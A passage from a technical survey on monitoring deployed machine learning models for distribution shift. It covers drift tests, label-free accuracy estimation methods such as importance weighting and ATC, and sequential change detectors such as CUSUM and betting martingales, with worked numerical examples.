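| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the model's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
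| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier for old and new images | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The model's own outputs worked best, and an operator already has them. They can also reflect a change in how features combine. In the two-feature example, a model that uses both features is 98.7% confident when they agree and 82.6% confident when they disagree. As the features disagreed more often, the share of less confident predictions would rise from 23% to 50%.

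Pullu and colleagues reproduced three of the methods from *Failing Loudly* with average errors of 3 to 5 percentage points, then tried several tests on 137.5 million rows from an online shop. The separate KS tests raised an alarm in every window, whether or not it had changed. Two ID columns differed between the reference and the later windows by more than the signal of interest. The researchers have not determined whether this was due to the many distinct values or to how they drew the samples, but removing such columns before testing is a sensible precaution.

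A faster approximation of MMD detected 80.4% of the windows with strong artificial drift and raised false alarms in 3.2% of the unchanged ones. It detected none of the windows with weak drift. These tests included an artificial label alongside the inputs, and the drift altered only the label, so the results provide little evidence of how well MMD detects changes in the inputs alone.

Joint tests can also be worse at finding a simple change. When Singh gradually raised people's ages by 20 years, the KS test detected the change on 90% of the days after it began. MMD with its default settings detected it on none, possibly because the 13 unchanged features diluted the difference. An operator should therefore run both separate tests and a joint test, and set the false alarm rate for all of them combined.

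### When a change in the inputs is harmless

A change in the inputs may not affect a model's accuracy. The change may be in a feature the model does not use. Google Flu Trends, for example, did not use searches for high school basketball. A change in a feature the model does use can also be harmless if the model remains accurate for the new values.

Rabanser and colleagues tested for changes in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of objects taken from all sides. When the old photographs showed one side of each object and the new ones showed the other, the tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which the researchers judged harmless.

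The two-feature example shows why a better test of the inputs would not solve this problem. Suppose C becomes uninformative instead of S. The features again agree 50% of the time, and the four combinations have the same frequencies as when S fails. A model that follows S keeps its 95% accuracy if C fails but falls to 50% if S fails. The inputs alone cannot distinguish these cases, and if the operator had recorded only S, its failure would not change the distribution of the inputs.

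### Weighting alarms by reliance

An operator with many alarms can start with the features the model relies on most. In a linear model, a change of Δ_j in the average of feature j changes the average prediction by w_j · Δ_j, where w_j is the feature's weight. Suppose a hospital's risk score rises by 0.5 points for each year of age and 0.01 points for each kilometre between the patient's home and the hospital. If new patients are 4 years older and live 20 kilometres further away, age raises the average score by 2 points and distance raises it by only 0.2, so the operator should investigate age first, even if distance has the larger PSI.

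For other models, the operator can multiply each feature's drift statistic by a measure of the model's reliance on that feature, such as the loss of accuracy when the feature's values are shuffled. The operator can use the product to rank alarms, but it does not guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate. Reliance measured on old data can also be misleading if the model treats the new values differently.

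*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares old and new cases by how much the model relies on each feature. It calculates Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features, and trains a classifier to distinguish the old cases' values from the new ones'. In a linear model with independent features, the value for feature j is w_j · (x_j − average x_j), so a feature with zero weight cannot cause an alarm. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) presents this as a check that an operator can run before the predictions reach users, since it requires no labels.

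In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two independent features, then raised the correlation between the features to 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each sample, KS tests on the features found no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while the same tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. But the label was still the product of the features, so an alarm here would not necessarily mean the model had become less accurate.

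Attribution monitoring can also miss a harmful change. If a rule follows S, every prediction is attributed entirely to S. When S becomes uninformative, it is still +1 half the time, so the distribution of its attributions stays the same while accuracy falls.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, report similar failures in more realistic models. FMMO is a monitoring system that combines four checks:

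- whether the features with the largest average Shapley values, and their order, have changed;
- whether a simple decision tree fitted to imitate the model now uses different features;
- whether a classifier can tell old inputs from new ones;
- whether the model's confidence implies lower accuracy.

It calls for an audit if any check raises an alarm. The researchers tested it on two types of tree-based model, mostly by adding noise to the inputs. On an artificial dataset, noise reduced one model's AUC (a measure of how well it ranks cases) from 94.7% to 84.6%, but its five most important features and their order stayed the same.

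In another test, researchers altered age and race in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the share the model wrongly flagged rose from 37.8% to 70.4% in the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the other group. Age was not among the five most important features before or after the alteration, so a list of those features gave no warning that age had changed.

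These results are evidence against monitoring only the ranking of features. They are weaker evidence against Mougan and colleagues' method, which compares the whole distribution of attributions and can detect changes that don't affect the ranking.

FMMO's combined checks detected every change the researchers introduced, but the system flagged the model for an audit in all 22 comparisons, including those where performance barely moved. On a German credit dataset, one model's AUC was 75.7% before and after the researchers added noise, and the system still raised an alert. Zafar and colleagues did not test FMMO on unchanged data, and they acknowledge the risk of false alarms. The decision tree is a likely source of false alarms because refitting it to a new sample can change which features it uses even when the distribution is the same.

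Labelling a small number of cases can help separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Rabanser and colleagues used their classifier to find the cases that looked most unlike the old data, obtained labels for those and measured the model's accuracy on them. They needed labels for 0.1% to 1% of the cases in the sample. Low accuracy on these cases is a reason to investigate, but it can exaggerate the overall damage because they are the most unusual cases in the window.

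## Estimating accuracy without labels

Sometimes an operator cannot label even a small sample because the outcomes are not yet known. A lender, for example, must wait to see which borrowers default. Until then, the only new data are the model's inputs and outputs. Several methods combine these with old labelled data to estimate the model's current accuracy, and each depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

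### Reweighting old errors

Suppose a model uses one binary input, x, and predicts a positive label when x = 1. In the old data, half the cases are positive, and x equals 1 for 90% of positives and 30% of negatives. The model is therefore wrong for 10% of positives and 30% of negatives, which gives an overall error rate of 20%. Later, the share of cases with x = 1 rises from 60% to 80%.

*Importance weighting* estimates the new error under covariate shift, when P(Y|X) stays the same:

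1. Give each old case the weight w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).
2. Multiply each old case's loss by its weight and take the average.

The old error rate is 25% when x = 1 and 12.5% when x = 0. The weights are 0.80/0.60 = 1.33 and 0.20/0.40 = 0.50, so the estimate is

0.60 · 1.33 · 25% + 0.40 · 0.50 · 12.5% = 22.5%.

When there are many features, analysts usually train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and convert its predicted odds into weights for the old cases. The old data must contain cases like the new ones, since reweighting can't make up for a type of patient who never appeared.

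Under label shift, P(X|Y) stays the same, so x still equals 1 for 90% of positives and 30% of negatives. If π is the new share of positives,

0.90π + 0.30(1 − π) = 0.80,

which gives π = 83.3%. The estimated error is 0.833 · 10% + 0.167 · 30% = 13.3%.

Solving for π means dividing by the 60-point gap between 90% and 30%, which magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 new cases, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for the share with x = 1 and 2.1 points for π. If the gap were 10 points, the standard error of π would be about 13 points. The calculation can also show that the assumption of label shift alone is wrong. If x equalled 1 in 95% of new cases, π would be 108%, so label shift alone could not explain the change.

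Another approach uses the model's predicted probabilities to find the label frequencies that best explain the new inputs. The probabilities must be correct for every class, a property that *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls complete calibration.

### Why no method works for every shift

The two estimates, 22.5% and 13.3%, come from identical unlabelled data, yet one implies that the model has become worse and the other that it has improved. Any method that uses only these data must give the same answer in both situations, so it will be wrong in at least one, however many new cases it has.

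Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions together leave one possible P(Y|X). Suppose they leave two, and a classifier predicts 0 wherever the first gives a higher probability of Y = 1 than the second, and 1 wherever it gives a lower one. The classifier's error rate is higher under the first than under the second, but the unlabelled data cannot show which is true.

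*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. An operator therefore has to use knowledge of how the data arise to choose which type of shift to assume. For example, an outbreak makes label shift plausible when x is fever and the label is flu, while covariate shift is more plausible when x is old age and the label is a fall.

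Leest and colleagues measured the error that results from choosing the wrong estimation method, using a model that predicts which music subscribers will cancel. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches new cases to old ones and transfers the old labels. Optimal transport assumes that the recorded inputs have changed while the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

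| Change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity wrongly recorded as zero for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting failed after the recording fault because it treated active users with missing records as if they had stopped listening. When both changes happened together, assuming no change worked better than either correction.

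### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a method that needs only the model's confidence in each prediction. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) has two steps:

1. On old labelled data, find the threshold t for which the share of cases with confidence below t equals the error rate.
2. Estimate the new error rate as the share of new cases with confidence below t.

If a model gets 100 of 1,000 old cases wrong, the confidence threshold t lies just above the 100th-lowest confidence. If 180 of 1,000 new cases fall below t, the estimated error is 18%. The cases below t need not be the ones the model gets wrong, but the method assumes that the new data, like the old, has as many correct predictions below t as wrong predictions above it.

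The table shows the average error of four methods in percentage points, after a standard recalibration on old data. This version of ATC measures confidence by entropy, which uses the probabilities of all the classes.

| New data | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new photographs and drawings | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
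| Online comments | 10.8 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, unfamiliar subtypes | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unfamiliar subtypes | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large for most decisions.

Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC works in a simple model with a spurious feature, however much that feature's correlation with the label changes. Their proof assumes that the stable feature determines the label perfectly, so P(Y|X) never changes. In the two-feature example, however, the stable feature C matches the label only 80% of the time. When S becomes uninformative, the error of a model that uses both features rises from 5% to 50%. Importance weighting and average confidence both estimate 9%, and ATC estimates 11% if ties are broken at random. The estimates rise a little because C and S disagree more often, but they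 stay far below 50% because they still rely on the old relation between S and the label.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimators on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between estimated and actual accuracy, which is 1 when the estimates put the models in the right order. The table shows results for ATC and for a method based on agreement between models.

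| New data | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificially corrupted images | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Online comments | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Tumour images from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert, women with disease | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The last three rows test groups in which a spurious feature points to the wrong label. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models make wrong predictions with high confidence there, for example when they classify blond men as not blond. The estimators did much better on groups defined by category without a strong spurious correlation, which supports this explanation. Good results on corrupted images are therefore poor evidence that an estimator will detect when a shortcut fails.

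### Disagreement between models

Another way to estimate accuracy is to train two models on the same data with different random starting points and count how often their predictions agree. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that, on data like the training data, the rate of agreement is approximately equal to accuracy. This relies on calibration, meaning that if 80% of trained models predict "cat" for a certain kind of image, about 80% of those images show cats. A shift in the data can break this calibration, and agreement may then differ from accuracy.

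Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a pattern that does not require agreement to equal accuracy. Their method has three steps:

1. Take several neural networks and measure how often each pair agrees on old data and on new data.
2. Fit a line, Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Apply the same line to each model's old accuracy to estimate its new accuracy.

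For images with artificial fog, the slope a was 0.870 and the intercept b was −0.239. A model with 95% accuracy on clear images has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192 for foggy images, which corresponds to 88.3% accuracy. The line fitted to the models' true accuracies gives 87.4%.

A refined version had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on eight datasets where the plotted points lay close to a line. The errors were 5.5 percentage points on tumour images and 5.0 on wildlife photographs, where the plotted points did not lie close to a line. ATC was off by about 12 percentage points on both. An operator can check without labels whether agreement follows a line, and if it does not, that gives some warning that the estimate may be poor.

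There are several conditions under which agreement stops tracking accuracy:

- The models' old and new accuracies may not follow a line at all. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) gives the question-answering dataset SearchQA as another example.
- The models may not be neural networks. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between other kinds of model, such as random forests, could follow a line with a different slope from accuracy.
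- The models may share a shortcut. Two models that both follow S always agree, even when S is wrong half the time.
- P(Y|X) may change while the inputs stay the same. Agreement is then unchanged, so the points lie on a perfect line with a = 1 and b = 0, and the method reports that accuracy has not changed.

Other methods raise alarms based on disagreement between models. Detectron trains a new model to match the original on old data but disagree with it on new data, and treats extensive disagreement as a sign of harm. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, tested Detectron on health survey data. With 1,000 new cases and no shift, it raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 runs. They explain that a new model can often disagree with the original in unfamiliar regions even when the original is right. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment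 Without Labels* (2025) proposes a disagreement method that avoids retraining and is designed to ignore harmless shifts.

### Changes that leave the inputs untouched

The earlier impossibility result does not settle whether an operator can detect a change, but detection is also impossible without new labels if P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not.

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the new inputs, f the fixed model and T any statistic computed from the inputs and the model's outputs:

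T = g(X₁, …, Xₙ, f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ)).

Because the model f is fixed, its inputs determine its outputs, so T is a function of the inputs alone. If the joint distribution of the inputs does not change, neither does the distribution of T. This holds even if T also uses old labelled data or independent random numbers, because the change does not affect those either. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm before the change therefore has a 5% chance of an alarm afterward, even if accuracy has fallen to zero. This is true of tests based on input drift, confidence, Shapley values or disagreement between models.

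In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) simulated such a change in data on 1.37 million loans. None of the label-free measures changed at all in any period. This was inevitable because none of them used the labels, so the experiment illustrates the proof but adds no evidence for it.

A spurious relation can fail this way because it often depends on something that was not recorded. In the earlier blood test example, nobody recorded how unwell a patient looked, so a switch to scheduled testing could leave all the inputs looking the same.

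Other features can reveal the failure if they also carry information about the label. In the two-feature example, C and S agree with probability 0.80r + 0.20(1 − r), where r is S's match rate. If C has not changed, a fall in agreement from 77% to 50% implies that r has fallen from 95% to 50%. A failure of C could cause the same drop, so a third feature, D, is needed to tell which one failed. D might, for example, match the label 70% of the time and be independent of C and S given the label.

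| Features compared | Agreement before | If S fails | If C fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and S | 77% | 50% | 50% |
| D and S | 68% | 50% | 68% |
| D and C | 62% | 62% | 50% |

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) generalised this idea by assuming that the label and at most m features shift together, while the distribution of the other features, given the label and the shifted features, stays the same. The new inputs then determine the new accuracy if there are enough of these other features and their distributions differ sufficiently between labels. The inputs cannot determine the accuracy if more than half the features may shift.

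SEES weights the old data so that its inputs resemble the new ones, using weights that depend only on the label and a few features. It then applies those weights to the old errors to estimate performance on the new data. On real datasets with natural shifts, it reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods. But SEES cannot test its own assumption. In the example, D would not help if its relation to the label had also changed.

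### Sequential harmful shift detection

Amoukou and colleagues developed a test that monitors unlabelled cases one at a time:

1. Use labelled data to train an *error estimator*, a second model that predicts the main model's error from the inputs.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a threshold q for high true error and a threshold q̂ for high estimated error. Among pairs for which fewer than 20% of the flagged cases have low true error, choose the pair that catches the largest share of high-error cases.
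3. Flag each new case whose estimated error is above q̂.
4. Raise an alarm when the share of flagged cases implies that high errors have become more common.

This is called a quantile test because q and q̂ are quantiles of the true and estimated errors. Suppose 20% of old cases have high error, and the estimator flags 15% of all old cases, 12% with high error and 3% with low error. If it flags 30% of new cases, and flagged cases with low error are still at most 3% of the total, then at least 27% of new cases have high error, up from 20%.

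The test also allows for sampling error. Let F_t be the share of new cases flagged up to time t, and A the share of old cases flagged despite having low error. The lower bound on the new share of high-error cases is

L_t = F_t − A − w_t − w_n,

where w_t and w_n are margins for the new and old samples. The test raises an alarm when L_t exceeds an upper bound on the old share by more than a chosen tolerance. The margin w_t comes from a confidence sequence, a set of bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check after every case. If the bounds for the old and new data each have a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

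A more sensitive version compares L_t with the old share of cases that were both flagged and high-error, which is 12% in the example. If the flagged share rises to 20%, L_t is 17% before the margins, which is high enough to trigger an alarm in this version but not in the original. Its guarantee is narrower, because errors among flagged cases can become more common without errors becoming more common overall.

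Both guarantees assume that the share of cases flagged despite low error does not rise above its old level. In the experiments this held about half the time, and when it didn't, the excess was often less than 1 percentage point. The violation is much larger in the two-feature example if the model follows S, the estimator flags cases where C and S disagree, and C fails. The flagged share then rises from 23% to 50%, and the share flagged despite a correct prediction rises from 19% to 47.5%. The test will eventually raise an alarm, although the model's error is still 5%.

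Amoukou and colleagues tested the sensitive version on four tabular datasets. They removed most cases of a certain kind from the training data, then gradually reintroduced them. Without labels, the test detected 83% of the shifts it detected with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. For a test of the average error that used estimated errors instead of true ones, the figures were 67% and 41%. These experiments suit the method, because the reintroduced cases had recognisable inputs on which the model was likely to do badly.

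In a harder evaluation, the researchers trained income models on each state's 2014 US census data and applied them to other states and years. The quantile test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The test of the average error detected only 1%. Because so few of the quantile test's alarms were false, an alarm is informative, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model is still accurate.

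### Using the estimates to choose labels

Label-free estimates can still help an operator decide what to do before labels arrive. For example, an operator who knows that either covariate shift or label shift applies can act without knowing which, if the estimated error is above the acceptable limit under both.

Error estimators can also rank cases for labelling, which requires less accuracy. Amoukou and colleagues' estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in errors on old data. Even so, the share of flagged cases that had high error after a shift was almost always at least three quarters, although up to half of all old cases could also count as "high".

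An operator who labels only the flagged cases will overestimate the overall error rate. Suppose the estimator flags 20% of cases, and the operator labels 100 random flagged cases and 100 random unflagged ones, finding 30 errors among the flagged cases and 4 among the unflagged. Weighting each group by its share of all cases gives an estimated error rate of 0.20 · 30% + 0.80 · 4% = 9.2%, whereas pooling the 200 labels without weights would give 17%. The weighted estimate does not require the error estimator to be right. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly uses a few labels to correct the bias in a model's predictions. The unflagged sample is essential because a shortcut can fail among cases that the estimator does not flag.

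## Detecting rising error with labels under continuous monitoring

When true labels arrive, an operator can measure a model's error directly, without the assumptions that label-free estimates need. The operator still has to distinguish a real rise in error from chance variation while checking the results every day.

### Why repeating an ordinary test causes false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. If the operator instead repeats a two-sided test at this level on all the data collected so far, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% after 10 equally spaced checks and 37% after 100. With unlimited checks it approaches certainty, because random fluctuations in the average eventually cross the threshold of any such test.

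In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) used simulated data to show that an ordinary test with a 10% false alarm limit respected the limit when used once but soon exceeded it when checked continuously. One remedy is to divide the 10% among the checks, giving the i-th check a share of 6/(π²i²). The shares add up to 1, so the limit holds, but the 100th check gets only 0.006% of the total. Dividing the limit this way made the test much less sensitive than one designed for continuous monitoring, because it ignores how much successive checks overlap.

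### False alarms and detection delay

Factories were monitoring production for changes long before anyone deployed a machine learning model. CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[ P_after(x_t) / P_before(x_t) ]).

Suppose a model's error rate may jump from 10% to 25%. Each error then adds log(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.92 to a running total, and each correct prediction subtracts about 0.18. The total tends to stay near zero before the change and to rise by about 0.09 per label after it. The operator raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

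*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes how well such a detector works with two quantities. The *average run length* is the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes. The *detection delay* is the time between a change and the alarm it sets off. Raising the threshold increases both. With a threshold of 8.9, the average run length in the example is at least 7,300 labels, which is a year at 20 labels a day. The detection delay is about 96 labels (8.9/0.092), or five days.

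CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average run length when the distributions before and after the change are both known. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) credits this result to Moustakides. But operators rarely know the post-change distribution in advance.

ADWIN, a popular detector from 2007, keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when its average clearly differs from that of the newer part. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) notes that the number of new observations ADWIN needs to detect a change grows with the inverse square of the change's size, so a rise in error half as large takes about four times as many. For large changes, the delay depends mainly on how often ADWIN runs its test. If it tests every 32 observations, the average delay is about 23 observations.

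### Two bounds and a tolerance

These detectors look for any rise in error, however small. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed an anytime-valid test for harmful shifts, in which the operator first fixes a tolerance ε, such as 5 percentage points. Let R₀ be the model's risk on the original data and R̄_t its average risk over the first t new cases. The test has three steps:

1. From old labelled cases, calculate an upper bound U that has at most a probability δ₀ of being below R₀.
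2. After each new label, calculate a lower bound L_t on R̄_t. The probability that L_t is ever above R̄_t, at any time, must be at most δ₁.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

If R̄_t never exceeds R₀ + ε, then

P(an alarm ever occurs) ≤ δ₀ + δ₁.

A false alarm means L_t is above U + ε while R̄_t is at most R₀ + ε, so at least one of the two bounds must be wrong.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guarantee requires only that the loss is bounded and the cases are independent. The new distribution can keep changing in any way. However, weekly forecasts with autocorrelated errors, such as those of Google Flu Trends, may well violate the independence requirement.

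Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a digit classifier, with a tolerance of 10 points and three alterations to the images: moving the digits, blurring the images, and drawing a zigzag across them. Only moving the digits consistently set off the alarm, because the other two alterations did little harm to the classifier, even though they look more damaging to a person.

### How many labels a five-point margin needs

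Hoeffding's inequality gives a rough estimate of how long an alarm takes. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the sample average exceeds the true average by more than w with probability at most exp(−2nw²). Setting this probability equal to δ gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2w²).

For a margin of 5 points and δ = 2.5% (half of a 5% false alarm limit), n is 3.69/0.005 ≈ 738 labels. At 20 labels a day, collecting them takes 37 days. A margin of 2.5 points would take four times as long, or 148 days.

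Suppose the error rate is 15 points higher from the first day of deployment and the tolerance is 5 points, which leaves 10 points for the margins of the two bounds. If 738 old labels have reduced one margin to 5 points, the other must also fall to 5 before L_t typically reaches the alarm level, and this again takes 37 days. A version of Hoeffding's bound that holds at all times needs roughly a quarter more labels, even if the operator tunes it for about this sample size, so the wait is closer to 46 days.

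Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin than necessary here because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. Bounds that adapt to the observed variance are tighter when errors are rare. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, these bounds gave a margin of about 2.5 points from 1,000 old labels.

### The cost of averaging from launch

A model that has worked well for a long time presents a different problem. Suppose it performs normally for 300 days and its error rate then jumps by 15 points. After d more days, the average since launch has risen by

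15d / (300 + d) points.

With a tolerance of 5 points, the rise in the average exceeds the limit only when d is more than 150. Unlimited labels would not shorten this delay, because sampling error does not cause it. If the margins of the two bounds add up to 2.5 points, the average has to rise by 7.5 points, which takes 300 days. A failure that lasts 100 days and then ends would never raise an alarm, because the average would rise by only 3.75 points.

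The proof still holds despite this delay, because the test checks whether the average risk since launch is too high, and that doesn't happen until day 150. This check is reasonable if the operator cares about total losses over the model's lifetime, but it is a poor way to detect a regime shift.

### Restarting the test

The standard solution is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of these tests does. The test that starts on the day of the change averages only over the days from then on, so the 300 normal days before it don't affect the average.

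Running many tests changes the guarantee, because a false alarm will usually happen eventually. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if each test has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length of the combined procedure is at least 1/α labels. At 20 labels a day, setting α = 1/7,300 therefore guarantees an average of at least a year between false alarms.

*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* gives the shortest delay that such a detector can achieve when the operator knows only the highest acceptable average loss. For long average run lengths it is approximately

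ln(average run length) / K,

where K measures how quickly evidence against the acceptable level can accumulate. If the limit is an error rate of 15% and the true rate has risen to 25%, K = 0.25 ln(0.25/0.15) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.85) ≈ 0.034. The delay is 8.9/0.034 ≈ 263 labels, or 13 days. That is longer than CUSUM's five days because CUSUM knew both error rates and had no tolerance, but it is far shorter than 150 days.

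Running a separate test from every starting point takes more and more computation as monitoring continues. *E-detectors* (2022) combines the tests by taking the sum or the maximum of their evidence. The sum gives a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, another classical detector, and the maximum gives a version of CUSUM. For some choices of test, a single running total can replace the separate tests.

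In *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) solved the related problem of detecting a change when even the original risk is unknown. They start a new confidence sequence at each step and raise an alarm when no single value lies within all the current bounds. For example, if early data imply an error rate between 8% and 12% and recent data imply one between 18% and 30%, no constant error rate fits both. The average run length is again at least 1/α. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends this work with procedures that aim for the shortest detection delay possible for each particular change.

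An operator might prefer the stronger guarantee, a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shekhar and Ramdas show that restarted tests can provide it if later tests use stricter thresholds. The detection delay then usually grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it has no upper bound. For a system that should run for years, an occasional false alarm is normally better than an ever-longer delay.

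### Betting on the current risk

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of its average. Their method imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model's loss will exceed a fixed limit r. After each label, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ_t(z_t − r),

where z_t is the loss and λ_t is a stake chosen from past data. With r = 0.15 and a stake of 1, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.85 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.85. If the expected loss never exceeds r, the game is never in the gambler's favour, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This holds even if the cases are not independent.

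A late change can still take longer to detect. With a fixed stake of 1 and an error rate of 10%, the gambler's wealth typically shrinks by about 8% per label, and the gambler must recover these losses after the change. Timans and colleagues' formula avoids the losses by setting the stake to zero while the average past loss is below r, here 15%. But if that average includes all 300 normal days, it does not reach 15% until 150 days after the error rate rises from 10% to 25%. By then, the earlier test could already have raised an alarm.

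They therefore also use a sliding window that counts only recent losses. If the window only sets the stake, the false alarm limit still holds, because the stake depends only on the past. If it also discards old betting wins and losses, the false alarm limit no longer covers the whole monitoring period. In their experiments on outlier detection and satellite images, the betting method had the shortest delays among the methods that controlled false alarms. Comparing the plain running average of losses with the error limit was faster but raised too many false alarms.

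### Stretching a few labels with synthetic ones

All these methods need enough labels after the change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces that number by using a second model to label the remaining cases. The second model's answers, called synthetic labels, may be wrong, so the method uses the true labels to measure and remove their bias. The estimated risk in each period is

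η · (synthetic error on unlabelled cases) + (true error on labelled cases) − η · (synthetic error on labelled cases),

where η controls how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels.

Suppose an operator has 20 labelled and 300 unlabelled cases. The deployed model is wrong on 12% of the unlabelled cases and 15% of the labelled ones according to the synthetic labels, but on 20% of the labelled ones according to the true labels. With η = 1, the estimate is 12% + 20% − 15% = 17%. The synthetic labels understate the error on the labelled cases by 5 points, so the method adds 5 points to the synthetic-label error on the unlabelled cases.

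If the labelled cases are a random sample from the same period, the estimate is correct on average however bad the second model is. The method uses earlier data to choose the η that minimises the estimate's variance. If the synthetic errors are unrelated to the true ones, the best η is zero and the estimate uses only the true labels. The alarm rule and its guarantee are the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

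The comparison of the two methods used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. It allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for most uses.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with synthetic labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, increasing noise | 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Question answering by a language model, harder questions | 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

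The synthetic labels shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. In the image task, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm. A better second model brought the alarm forward in question answering, from step 509 on average with a small model to step 450 with GPT-4.1. These shorter delays are useful where labels are expensive, but the method would not shorten the 150-day wait in the earlier example because it still averages from launch.

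### Betting that the data have changed

*Conformal test martingales* use the same gambling idea to test whether the data have changed at all. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. The test repeats three steps:

1. Give each new labelled case a score for how unusual it is, such as the size of the model's error.
2. Calculate a p-value, the share of cases so far with a higher score, breaking ties at random.
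3. Bet on the next p-value and update the wealth.

If the distribution has not changed, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the scores. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy has an advantage. After a harmful change, errors are larger and the p-values tend to be small. A gambler who expects this can bet so that each p-value p multiplies their wealth by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.1 raises the wealth by 40%, and a p-value of 0.9 reduces it by 40%.

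Ville's inequality limits false alarms. For a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 in a fair game,

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

An alarm threshold of 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. If every p-value after a change fell at random between 0 and 0.5, the wealth would typically grow from 1 to 100 in about 21 cases.

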